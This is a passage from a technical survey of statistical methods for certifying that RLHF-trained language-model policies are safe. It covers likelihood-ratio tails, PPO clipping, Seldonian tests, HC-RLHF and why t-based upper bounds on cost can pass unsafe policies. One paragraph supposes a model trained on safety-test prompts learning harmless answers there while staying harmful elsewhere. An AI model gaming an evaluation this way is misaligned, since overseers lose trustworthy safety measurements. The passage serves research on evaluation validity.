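Small changes in the token ratios compound over a long response. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.05, which corresponds to changes of about 5% in each token's probability. Their mean must be −0.05²/2 for the ratio to average 1. For a response of T tokens, the logarithm of the sequence ratio ρ is then normal with variance v = 0.0025T, and

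E[ρ²] = e^v

If n responses come from the old policy, their reweighted average is about as precise as an average of n/E[ρ²] fresh responses from the new policy, where E[ρ²] is the second moment of the likelihood ratio. This number is the effective sample size.

| Response length in tokens | E[ρ²] | Effective sample size of 10,000 responses | Share of responses that supplies half the average ratio |
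| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.6 | 6,065 | 1 in 4 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 821 | 1 in 18 |
| 4,000 | 22,000 | 0.45 | 1 in 1,300 |

At 4,000 tokens, ten thousand responses are worth less than one. The usual monitoring statistic hides this, because it is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

for observed ratios wᵢ, and it can never fall below 1. It also depends on the sample containing the large ratios. At 4,000 tokens, half of the second moment comes from about one response in eight billion, so the sample version will be far too small and the estimated effective sample size far too large. Nor would the average KL divergence per token reveal the problem. It is 0.00125 in all three rows.

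In this example, ρ is lognormal, so all its moments are finite and its tail falls faster than any power law. But the tail falls more slowly than that of any sub-Weibull distribution. An analysis that assumes sub-Weibull variables therefore doesn't cover scores reweighted by a lognormal ratio, even if the scores themselves are bounded.

The geometric mean in group sequence policy optimisation keeps the ratio from varying much. In the 1,000-token example, the logarithm of that mean has a standard deviation of only 0.0016. Li, Tian and colleagues trained with a clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 for it. However, *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the geometric mean is not the exact correction for the whole response. Scores weighted by it do not average to the new policy's expected score, so a confidence bound on their average would not be a bound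 on that expected score. PPO's token ratios have a related limitation, because each one corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the chance of reaching that point in the response.

### Measured ratios when the data are stale

The calculation above assumed independent, normal changes. Real ones needn't be either, and the published measurements suggest tails at least as heavy.

Many training systems now generate responses with a slightly old copy of the policy so that generation and learning can run at the same time. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses from a policy 10 steps behind. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, first declined and then collapsed. The divergence between the two copies then jumped, and reward and held-out accuracy fell sharply, even though the researchers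 had truncated the sequence ratios at 8. They saw the same order of events on other reasoning tasks, so the effective sample size is a useful warning sign, but this doesn't prove that the ratios alone caused the collapse.

*TeamTR* (2026) reports the weights themselves, for teams of three agents built on Qwen3-8B that train one after another. When the original responses were reused, the effective sample size was 42% of the batch after one agent had changed and 18% after two. Between these two cases, the 99th percentile of the ratio rose from 12.8 to 38.5 and the maximum from 87 to 312. A lognormal ratio with an effective sample size of 42% would have a 99th percentile of about 5.7 rather than 12.8, so the real tail was heavier than the example's. The exact figures need some caution because, for the second case, the paper lists a 95th percentile of 6.1 but also puts 5.8% of ratios above 10,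 which cannot both be true of one pooled sample.

Heavy tails can appear even in the ratios of single tokens. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on an arithmetic game while the copy generating its training data kept its initial weights. The effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the actual sample size at step 11. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed with the same mean, this would have happened at step 14. From step 11 onwards, the trained model diverged from a model trained on fresh data, and by step 30 the divergence was 152 times that between two independent runs with fresh data.

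### When two engines disagree about the same policy

Likelihood ratios can differ from 1 even before the policy has changed. Labs usually generate responses with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The two load the same weights but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Li, Zhou and Lan credit Yao and colleagues with reporting this in 2025 for two widely used engines.

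Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, explain why the problem is worse for unlikely tokens. A network gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If the engines' logits differ by at most ε, then for small ε the log-ratio of a token with probability p is at most about

2ε(1 − p)

Rounding error has almost no effect on a token with probability 0.999, but a rare token gets nearly the full error. The errors on sampled rare tokens also tend to go in the same direction, because the inference engine is more likely to pick a token when its own rounding has raised that token's probability. Over a long response, these errors add up instead of cancelling.

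This bound is informative only if ε is small, and ε depends on the kind of model. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks. The largest logit difference was 1.00 in the dense model and 10.47 in the mixture of experts. With ε at 10.47, the bound would allow a log-ratio of about 21, which is no restriction in practice.

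They then measured how far apart the two engines' log-odds were on about 12 million sampled tokens from each model. If ε_t is that difference for one token and p is the training engine's probability, the ratio is exactly

k = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε_t)

The 99.9th percentile of |ε_t| was 0.69 in the dense model and 2.04 in the mixture of experts, and the maximums were 2.13 and 19.38. Small rounding differences can send a token to different experts, and the two engines chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of the positions examined. Logit differences were wider where the engines disagreed more, but even at positions with no disagreement, the standard deviation was about three times the dense model's. Routing disagreement, as measured, therefore explains only part of the tail.

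After reinforcement learning, exp(ε_t) had an extremely heavy tail in the mixture-of-experts model. Across 510,915 tokens, it averaged 7.07, but its square averaged 9.2 million. The factor 1 − p reduces the effect of this tail, and the corresponding second moment with that factor was 22.9, so the effective sample size of the token ratios was roughly 4%. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. All these numbers are rough because the tail is so heavy. A single token with exp(ε_t) near 2.2 million could produce the 9.2 million average.

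A heavy-tailed ratio doesn't always ruin training, however. Yu and colleagues also trained three mixture-of-experts models with the exact, untruncated token ratio. Compared with no correction, average accuracy rose for two of them (from 31.0% to 32.5%, and from 68.3% to 68.7%) and fell slightly for the third. Their truncated ratio did best on all three. The model with the extreme second moment is small and old, so its figures may not apply to current models.

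Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* that the problem can also build up over a run. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the direct ratio between the training policy and the inference policy, the band between the 2nd and 98th percentiles kept widening and became extremely large within 1,840 steps. In a separate comparison on one batch, most of the extreme values came from low-probability tokens.

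Whether these heavy tails affect a confidence guarantee depends on where the test responses come from. A procedure that reweights old responses inherits the tail of the sequence likelihood ratio. A held-out safety test that samples fresh responses from the finished policy needs no ratio. If it also samples with the same inference engine that will serve users, the engine mismatch doesn't affect it either.

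### What clipping leaves in the gradient

Each token contributes its advantage times its likelihood ratio times the gradient of its log-probability to the policy gradient. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) shows that if w is the weight from the advantage and the ratio, and p is the sampled token's probability, the derivative is w(1 − p) for the sampled token's logit and −w times the corresponding token's probability for every other logit. The length of this gradient vector is at most √2 · |w|. A very large gradient at the network's output must therefore come from the advantage or the ratio, although earlier layers can amplify it.

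PPO's clipping limits large ratios only when the advantage is positive. For each token, the objective uses the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If ρ is 10 and A is +1, the smaller value is the clipped 1.2, and the gradient is zero. If A is −1 instead, the smaller value is −10, so the full ratio stays in the gradient. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO, because the gradient for a poor response grows without limit as its log-ratio increases, and a few such responses can dominate their group. Some implementations also cap the ratio when A is negative, for example at 3.

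### Gradient tails on control tasks and in language models

The main study of heavy-tailed gradients in PPO predates PPO's wide use in language models. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) trained policies on eight simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run. They reported the fourth root of the kurtosis of the gradient norms, where kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised values. For a normal distribution, this fourth root is about 1.31.

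Garg and colleagues began with the first gradient step on each batch, when the likelihood ratio is still exactly 1. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. When they divided each gradient by its advantage, the heavy tail disappeared, so the advantages were responsible. Most of the outliers were negative advantages, which they attribute to a critic that overestimated the scores of some actions.

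Next they took further gradient steps on a fixed batch, which moved the policy away from the one that had generated the data. The tails of the policy's gradients grew heavier with each step, particularly early in training, as did those of the likelihood ratios. When they divided the gradients by the ratios, the kurtosis stayed constant across the steps. They also found that PPO's clipping offsets much of this growth, and that a robust way of averaging gradients nearly matched the clipped version.

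A simple case shows how little movement the ratio needs. Control policies often draw an action from a normal distribution. If the old and new policies have the same mean but standard deviations σ_old and σ_new, with σ_new the larger, the ratio has a power-law tail with index

α = σ_new² / (σ_new² − σ_old²)

Increasing the standard deviation by 10% gives an α of about 5.8. Increasing it by about 41% lowers α to 2, where the variance becomes infinite.

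High kurtosis, like a bend in a Q-Q plot, does not by itself show that a distribution is heavy-tailed. The exponential distribution is not heavy-tailed, yet the fourth root of its kurtosis is 1.73. The measurements therefore show departures from normality that increase during training and with distance from the data, but they do not establish infinite variance.

Only part of the mechanism applies to language models. GRPO has no critic and caps its advantages, which removes the source of heavy tails that Garg and colleagues found at the first step. Tokens are also discrete, so the normal-distribution formula doesn't apply. The second source remains, because likelihood ratios still spread as the policy moves away from the one that generated its data. This effect compounds over thousands of tokens when an algorithm uses the whole-response ratio.

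Later work has found heavy-tailed gradient noise in language models, but in training that didn't involve reward models, advantages or likelihood ratios. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports it for a small model during pretraining, with noise that grows in proportion to the gradient. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares gradient errors from fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on question answering to samples from a fitted stable distribution. The match improved from about step 1,250, but a good visual match over the observed range is limited evidence about the far tail.

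In reinforcement learning, the evidence is mostly about whole training runs. Ye and colleagues saw late spikes in the gradient norm under GRPO along with a collapse in reward, and Huang and colleagues saw a brief spike just before a collapse in a tool-use task. Both plotted only one gradient norm per update, so the distribution across responses is unknown from these curves. Repeating the 2021 study on a preference-trained language model would require measuring the gradient norm for every response at successive steps on a fixed batch. That should now be practical, since Huang and colleagues already compute exact gradient norms for individual responses during training with little overhead.

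## How do existing methods certify a policy trained on preferences?

The main existing methods train a candidate policy by any procedure, then test it on data that training never used. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the confidence bound used in that test. Heavy-tailed gradients can spoil a training run, but they don't by themselves invalidate the guarantee.

### One test on data set aside

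The 2015 procedure of Thomas and colleagues splits the data into two parts. It uses the first to choose one candidate policy and the second to compute a confidence bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound is above the user's minimum, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The 2019 Seldonian framework of Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues is usually implemented the same way.

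The proof that the error stays at δ is short. Let D₁ be the training part, D₂ the test part, and g(π) a measure of undesirable behaviour that is above 0 when policy π is unacceptable. Suppose that for every policy π chosen without looking at D₂, the upper bound U satisfies

Pr( g(π) > U(π, D₂) ) ≤ δ

Given D₁, the candidate π_c is fixed and D₂ is still a fresh sample, so the inequality applies to π_c. The procedure makes an error only if it returns a candidate with g(π_c) > 0. It returns a candidate only when U(π_c, D₂) ≤ 0, so every error requires g(π_c) > U(π_c, D₂), which has probability at most δ. This bound holds for every D₁, so it also holds on average over D₁.

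The proof doesn't depend on how training went. A collapsed run or a bug in the optimiser makes the candidate less likely to pass but doesn't affect the test's validity.

The proof fails if the candidate depends on D₂. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a procedure that tests two policies on all the data and returns one that passes. Each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability δ, so the procedure can err with probability up to 2δ. If 20 bad candidates were tested independently with δ = 0.05, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

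Training on the test data is worse, because training then selects for whatever improves the test result. If a language model's training prompts include every prompt in the safety test, the model could learn harmless answers to those prompts and stay harmful on others. Its harm scores on the test would be low and consistent, so the upper bound on harm would be close to the test average and understate the harm on new prompts. Fitting the scoring network to the test prompts causes a similar problem, because its scores on those prompts may then differ systematically from its scores on new ones.

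A lab whose candidate fails the test will probably adjust something and try again. If it reuses the same test data, the second candidate depends on the result of the first test. Thomas and colleagues accept some of this dependence in a version of their algorithm that runs repeatedly. It keeps old test data because a larger test set gives tighter bounds, and they expect the resulting bias to be small. Even with new data each time, the chances of error add up, to at most kδ over k tests. Thomas (2017) gives this bound in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, correcting the original paper's figure of 2δ.

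### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if its guarantee rests on only one assumption, that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. Here, this means that the rules generating situations and rewards stay the same over time. They call an algorithm semi-safe if it would be safe except that it also makes a false but reasonable assumption, such as that a sample mean is normally distributed.

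Existing methods offer one safe bound and two semi-safe ones, all computed from data collected under old policies. For each recorded trajectory (a whole sequence of actions and rewards), they rescale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the likelihood ratio. The resulting values X₁, …, X_n average to the new policy's performance, but they have a long upper tail because the ratio does.

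The safe bound cuts the tail off. It replaces each Xᵢ with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c) for some threshold c, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean is above

Ȳ − s_Y · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ and s_Y are the mean and standard deviation of the truncated values. This is an empirical Bernstein bound, applied to variables that lie between 0 and c. It remains valid for the original variables because truncation can only lower the mean, so anything below the mean of Y is also below the mean of X. The likelihood ratios can therefore have any upper tail at all, including one with infinite variance.

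The last term grows in proportion to the threshold c. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.0086c, so a threshold of 100 subtracts 0.86 from a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. A lower threshold subtracts less but discards more of the mean. Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest, for the same reason that they separate training from testing.

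The truncation gives only a lower bound on the mean of X. If X measures harm and the user needs an upper bound, lowering the largest values makes the policy look safer than it is. A safety test on harmful responses therefore can't use this bound unless something else limits how much truncation lowers the mean.

The two semi-safe bounds are a one-sided t-interval and a bootstrap. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the observed values, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means in place of a normal distribution. It also corrects for bias and skew. Thomas and colleagues note that both bounds can have error rates above δ for some distributions. They defend the bootstrap partly by noting that medical researchers routinely rely on it, but that doesn't show that it works on likelihood ratios.

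The weaker assumptions require more data. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task, the safe bound produced improvements from 900 trajectories but never changed the policy when given 50. Restricting the search to policies near the old one, with the distance chosen by cross-validation, reduced the 900 to 400. In the repeated version of the algorithm, the bootstrap could certify improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. Thomas and colleagues found no false approvals on two of their three tasks and a rate below 0.6% on Mountain Car for every bound, compared with an allowed rate of 5%.

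They argue that a semi-safe algorithm makes sense when the environment is likely to change anyway, since a slightly wrong normality assumption may then be the smaller problem. This is a fair point about language models, whose users don't send prompts from a fixed distribution. But the two problems can occur together, and a lab can more easily check for a change in prompts after deployment than for a rare response that its test sample never contained.

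### How HC-RLHF applies the test to language models

High-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), by Chittepu and colleagues, builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues. Safe RLHF collects separate human judgements of which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model r, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model C. Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula, so a higher cost means people are more likely to judge the response the more harmful one.

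Safe RLHF maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below zero. HC-RLHF replaces the second condition during training with a deliberately pessimistic one:

mean(C) + K · sd(C) ≤ τ

Here τ is the threshold that the user sets, and the mean and standard deviation come from sampled responses. The multiplier is

K = 4 · t_B/√B + 2 · t_n/√n

where B is the batch size, n is the size of the safety test, and t_B and t_n are the 1 − δ quantiles of the t-distribution with B − 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The inflation is meant to compensate for the many times that training checks the constraint on the same data.

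After training, HC-RLHF runs the safety test. It scores m responses with the cost model and computes

U = C̄ + t · s/√m

where C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m costs and t is the 1 − δ quantile with m − 1 degrees of freedom. It returns the policy if U is at most τ. (The printed algorithm compares the bound on the raw costs with 0, which is correct only when τ is 0. For any other threshold, one has to subtract τ from each cost first.) The proof needs each response to be a sample from the candidate itself.

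The experiments used δ = 0.1 and a safety test of 4,000 examples. At that size, U is 0.02 standard deviations above the sample mean. The training constraint is much stricter. If B is the 128 responses that the four GPUs process at each step, K is about 0.5, so training aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, about 25 times the margin the test requires.

The standard-deviation term also changes what the policy learns. To reduce sd(C), the training signal for each response must include its squared distance from the average cost. With K at 0.5, a response 10 standard deviations above the average gets a penalty of 10 units from the ordinary cost term and another 25 from the squared term. Squaring also makes tails heavier: if the tail of the costs falls like exp(−t), the tail of their squares falls only like exp(−√t). The squared term also penalizes costs below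 the average, so a response more than 4 standard deviations below it gets a worse signal than an average response, even though the cost model scores it as much safer. These effects may make training noisier, but they can't affect the validity of the test that follows.

### The normality assumption and the missing zero

The HC-RLHF theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a policy whose expected cost exceeds τ is at most δ. It assumes that the individual cost estimates are normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues also state this assumption as normality of the sample mean. The two versions are equivalent for independent draws, because Cramér's theorem implies that their mean is exactly normal only if the draws themselves are normal.

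No reward model produces exactly normal scores, so in practice the guarantee depends on the central limit theorem. Chittepu and colleagues write that the sample mean approaches a normal distribution however the individual values are distributed, but the theorem requires a finite variance. Bounded scores meet that requirement, but the theorem doesn't specify how many samples are enough when very high costs are rare. HC-RLHF with a t-interval is semi-safe in the terms of the 2015 paper.

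The direction of the tail also matters more here than it did in 2015. When the reweighted returns have a long upper tail, a sample that misses the largest values underestimates the mean, which tends to make a lower bound too cautious. HC-RLHF needs an upper bound on cost, so a sample that misses the largest costs makes the policy look safer than it is.

An appendix gives an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces the normality assumption with known limits a and b on the cost:

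U = C̄ + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

This version is safe in the 2015 sense if the limits are correct but, as with any learned score, the limits are hard to know. With 4,000 samples, costs between −20 and 20, and a standard deviation of 5, the margin would be 0.68 instead of 0.10. A candidate that clears the threshold by half a standard deviation, or 2.5 points, would still pass.

Another weakness, unrelated to heavy tails, is that a cost of zero has no fixed meaning, because Bradley-Terry training fits only the differences between costs. If a policy has an average cost of −3 and the threshold is 0, adding 5 to every cost makes the same policy fail. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training loss that push up the costs of harmful responses and push down those of harmless ones, which helps give zero a fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so whether a score below zero means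 "acceptably harmless" depends on where training happened to put the zero.

Certifying an improvement over the old policy would avoid this problem, because any constant cancels when one policy's cost is subtracted from the other's. It would also give the developer a safe fallback after a failed test, since the old policy cannot fall below a floor set by its own performance. HC-RLHF instead counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition and lets the developer decide whether to go back to the base model, which the procedure doesn't certify and which may itself be above the threshold.

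### What the HC-RLHF experiments tested

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, with a threshold of 0 and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from a larger set. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none had an average cost above the threshold on a large held-out dataset.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 30 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

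p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%, just under the 10% that the guarantee allows. The result is therefore consistent with the guarantee, but only barely enough to support it. Since the runs drew on the same pool of data, it also says little about how the procedure would do with a different pool.

More importantly, the experiment didn't challenge the safety test, because every candidate was acceptable according to the cost model. A test that approved everything would also have had zero failures. That result came from training, probably including the wide margin in its constraint. Testing the bound itself requires candidates slightly above the threshold and a count of how often the test wrongly passes them. One could do this without more training runs by taking a single policy, estimating its average cost from a very large sample, setting the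 threshold just below that value, and repeating the test on thousands of fresh samples of 4,000 responses. If the bound is valid, the policy should pass at most 10% of these tests.

The other experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at five thresholds, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF produced an acceptable policy at all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF did so at 0, −4 and −7 but not at −9 or −12. Each threshold had only one trial, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few to establish a failure rate for Safe RLHF. It is also too few for HC-RLHF, because even when the thresholds are pooled, no failures in five trials is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. HC-RLHF also both tightens the training constraint and adds a safety test, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects, so the stricter constraint alone could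 explain the result.

The HC-RLHF paper claims that its method, unlike Safe RLHF, provides its guarantee for any threshold and dataset size. This follows from the theorem if costs are exactly normal. With real costs, the accuracy of the approximation behind the t-interval depends on the number of test samples, so the claim is too strong.

All of these results rely on the learned cost model's scores. For some independent evidence, GPT-4o-mini rated the harmlessness of the two Llama models' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer higher on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's higher on 29, with 25 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. Still, these ratings come closer than the certified numbers to measuring what people would consider harmful.

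### Aiming at the true reward

Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) offer a more ambitious guarantee in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, POSTPI, takes an initial policy, a confidence level and a dataset of preferences. The probability that it returns a policy worse than the initial one, as measured by the true, unobserved reward, is guaranteed to be at most δ. HC-RLHF, by contrast, treats the learned cost as the quantity of interest. Tse and colleagues prove the guarantee and report that POSTPI reliably achieved it in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated control tasks. These tasks have a programmed reward that researchers can hide from the algorithm and later use to check the result, but no comparable check exists for a language model that serves the public.

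Preferences can support a claim about expected true reward only with some assumption about how choices relate to the size of rewards, and large gaps between rewards make this difficult. Suppose the old policy always writes an ordinary response. The new policy writes a response that is 1 point better 90% of the time and a bad one the other 10%. If the bad response is 8 points below the ordinary one, the new policy is better by 0.1 points on average. If it is 20 points below, the new policy is worse by 1.1 points on average.

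Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the bad response to the ordinary one about once in 3,000 comparisons in the first case and once in 485 million in the second. The chance that people never choose the bad response in a dataset of 1,000 such comparisons is 72% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. So the data would usually be the same whether or not the update is an improvement.

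Given such data, a valid procedure must either decline to update or rely on an assumption that rules out gaps above 9 points, the level at which the new policy stops being better. A cap on rewards would do this, as would a restricted family of reward functions that lets comparisons between other responses determine the gap. Each comparison records only a choice between two responses, so the data contain no extreme values. The problem of rare, very large values instead arises in the assumption that converts choices into rewards.

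The algorithm in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) also starts from preferences. It uses existing comparisons between trajectories to form a prior over the unknown environment and reward, collects further comparisons, and then outputs a policy that is close to the best one with high probability. This is a stronger guarantee than no decline, but it applies only to a particular way of learning, whereas the held-out test works for a candidate from any source. This difference matters for language models, whose training pipelines rarely match the conditions of a theorem.

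The table compares the bounds available to the methods that certify an average score. "Reweighted" means multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

| Method and bound | What it certifies | What it assumes about tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 method, truncated empirical Bernstein bound | expected return is at or above the floor | reweighted returns are never negative; their upper tail can have any shape |
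| 2015 method, t-interval | the same | the mean of the reweighted returns is close to normal |
| 2015 method, bootstrap | the same | the sample contains enough of the tail for resampling to reproduce its effect |
| HC-RLHF, t-interval | expected learned cost is at or below the threshold | costs are normal, or the sample is large enough for their mean to be close to normal |
| HC-RLHF, Hoeffding bound | the same | costs stay within known limits |

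## How do rare large values break variance-based bounds?

In a held-out safety test, the upper bound on a policy's mean cost can fail in two ways. It can be too low, falling below the true mean more often than δ allows, so that too many unsafe policies pass. It can also be valid but vacuous, so high that safe policies fail too. Rare large values tend to make the bound too low if its width is computed from the sample alone, and vacuous if it relies on a known range.

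### Four ways to bound a mean

Suppose a test has n independent costs with mean C̄ and sample standard deviation s. Each bound below adds a margin to C̄. The true standard deviation is σ, the lowest and highest possible costs are a and b, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The last column gives the margin at δ = 0.1 for 4,000 costs between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5.

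| Bound | Margin added to C̄ | What it assumes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student t | t · s/√n | the sample mean is close to normal, and s is close to σ | 0.10 |
| Chebyshev, one-sided | σ · √((1 − δ)/(δn)) | σ, or an upper limit on it, is known | 0.24 |
| Empirical Bernstein | s · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7(b − a) · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) | a and b are known | 0.26 |
| Hoeffding | (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | a and b are known | 0.68 |

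The one-sided Chebyshev bound, also called Cantelli's inequality, holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Its margin grows quickly as δ shrinks, reaching 31.6 standard errors at δ = 0.001, compared with 3.1 for the t-interval.

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, chose this inequality for returns reweighted by likelihood ratios. Hoeffding's inequality needs an upper limit on the ratio, which may not exist, and a t-interval needs a variance estimated from the same reweighted data. For scores between −1 and 1, their lower bound subtracts √((1 − δ) · E[ρ²]/(δn)), where E[ρ²] is the second moment of the ratio. With 10,000 responses, δ = 0.05 and the lognormal ratios described earlier, the subtracted term is 0.15 for responses of 1,000 tokens and 6.5 for responses of 4,000 tokens, which is more than three times the range of the scores.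 A language model has too many possible responses to compute E[ρ²] by summing over them all, and a sample estimate can be far too low.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derive their bound from Bennett's inequality, which has the margin

σ · √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) + (b − a) · ln(1/δ)/(3n)

Empirical Bernstein bounds replace the unknown σ with an upper limit, s + (b − a) · √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)), and split δ between bounding σ and bounding the mean, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). These changes make the variance term only slightly larger, but they make the range term about nine times larger at δ = 0.1. The range term dominates when the largest possible value is far above the ordinary ones. A textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), describes the overall loss from estimating the variance as relatively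 small, which is true only of the variance term.

### One response in 5,000

Suppose one in 5,000 of a policy's responses has a cost of 10,000 and the rest have a cost of −1. The expected cost is about +1, so the policy is unsafe if the threshold is 0. A safety test with δ = 0.1 draws 4,000 responses.

The chance that the sample contains no expensive response is

(1 − 1/5,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.45

In that case all 4,000 costs are −1, s is 0, and the t-based upper bound is −1, so the policy passes. The policy fails whenever the sample contains at least one high-cost response, because the sample mean alone is then at least 1.5. The test passes this unsafe policy 45% of the time, although its nominal error rate is 10%. If the ordinary costs varied with a standard deviation of 1, the bound in samples without a high-cost response would be about −0.98, and the policy would still pass.

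| Bound | Upper bound if the expensive response is missing (45% of samples) | Upper bound if it appears once (36% of samples) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student t | −1 | 4.7 |
| Chebyshev, σ known to be 141 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Empirical Bernstein, range known | 16.5 | 25.1 |
| Hoeffding, range known | 168.7 | 171.2 |

The other three bounds never pass the policy. But with 4,000 samples, they would also fail a harmless policy that never writes the high-cost response and always has a cost of −1, if they had to allow for the same range or standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality adds about 170 to the sample mean and the empirical Bernstein bound adds at least 17, while the lowest possible sample mean is 1 below the threshold. To pass the harmless policy, the empirical Bernstein bound would need about 70,000 samples and Hoeffding's inequality about 115 million.

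A better bound could reduce these numbers only to a limited extent. Consider a policy that produces the expensive response slightly more than once in 10,001 times, which puts its expected cost just above 0. Any test that passes a sample containing only −1s will wrongly pass this policy whenever the expensive response doesn't appear in the sample. To keep the probability of this error at or below 10%, the test needs at least 23,000 samples. The empirical Bernstein bound is therefore within about a factor of three of the best possible result here, and it is wide mostly because the sample contains too little information.

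This problem requires extreme costs. A response missing from more than 10% of samples of 4,000 occurs less than about once in 1,740 responses. To raise the average by 1 point, its cost must be over 1,740 points higher than an ordinary response's. If all costs fall within a 40-point range, a response that rare can change the average by at most 0.023 points, which is less than the t-interval's margin of 0.10 in the earlier example.

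So the example probably describes scores from a typical learned cost model poorly. It better describes costs multiplied by a sequence likelihood ratio, or harm as people would value it if one response in several thousand were catastrophic.

### Why the direction of the tail matters

A sample that includes a very large value has a high mean and a high standard deviation, so its confidence interval is wide. In a sample without one, both are low, so the interval is narrow and centered too low, and the upper bound is likely to fall below the true mean. A lower bound rarely ends up above the true mean, because samples with high means also have wide intervals.

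For the 4,000 costs in the example, the t-based upper bound at δ = 0.1 falls below the true mean in 45% of samples, while the t-based lower bound rises above it in only 0.9%.

According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The t-statistic is twice as skewed as the sample mean, and in the opposite direction. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, gives an expansion from a 1988 paper by Hall that turns this into an error rate. To a first approximation, the upper and lower bounds err with probability

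δ ± γ · (2z² + 1) · φ(z)/(6√n)

with the plus sign for the upper bound and the minus sign for the lower. Here γ is the skewness of the individual costs, z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. At δ = 0.1 the formula becomes 0.1 ± 0.125γ/√n. With 4,000 samples, the upper bound's error rate stays within one percentage point of 10% as long as the skewness is below about 5.

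A long upper tail therefore makes the 2015 method's t-based lower bound on return too cautious, but HC-RLHF's upper bound on cost too optimistic. A lower bound on reward is also too optimistic if the rewards have a long lower tail, as they did in several of the measurements on open reward models.

Heavy tails on both sides do much less harm. For a two-sided 95% interval, the one-sided errors largely cancel, and Owen's formula for the remaining coverage error is about

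(0.117/n) · (0.14κ − 2.12γ²)

where κ is the excess kurtosis. Kurtosis has a positive sign, so without skewness it makes the interval cover the mean slightly more often than 95% of the time. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) makes the same point about distributions with large kurtosis.

Bakirov and Székely showed in 2005 that the usual two-sided 5% t-test is valid at any sample size for every scale mixture of normal distributions, a result Müller (2020) cites in *A More Robust t-Test*. The earlier mixture of prompts with different standard deviations has an excess kurtosis of 73, but it is a scale mixture of this kind, so the test is still valid. High kurtosis alone is therefore not enough reason to distrust a t-interval, though strong skewness is.

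### The gamma simulation

Thomas and colleagues tested their three bounds on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a skewness of 1.4. They computed 95% lower bounds on the mean from samples of 20 to 2,000 values and counted how often each bound exceeded the true mean over 100,000 trials. The truncated empirical Bernstein bound never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate began well below the permitted 5% and approached it as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed at about 5% throughout.

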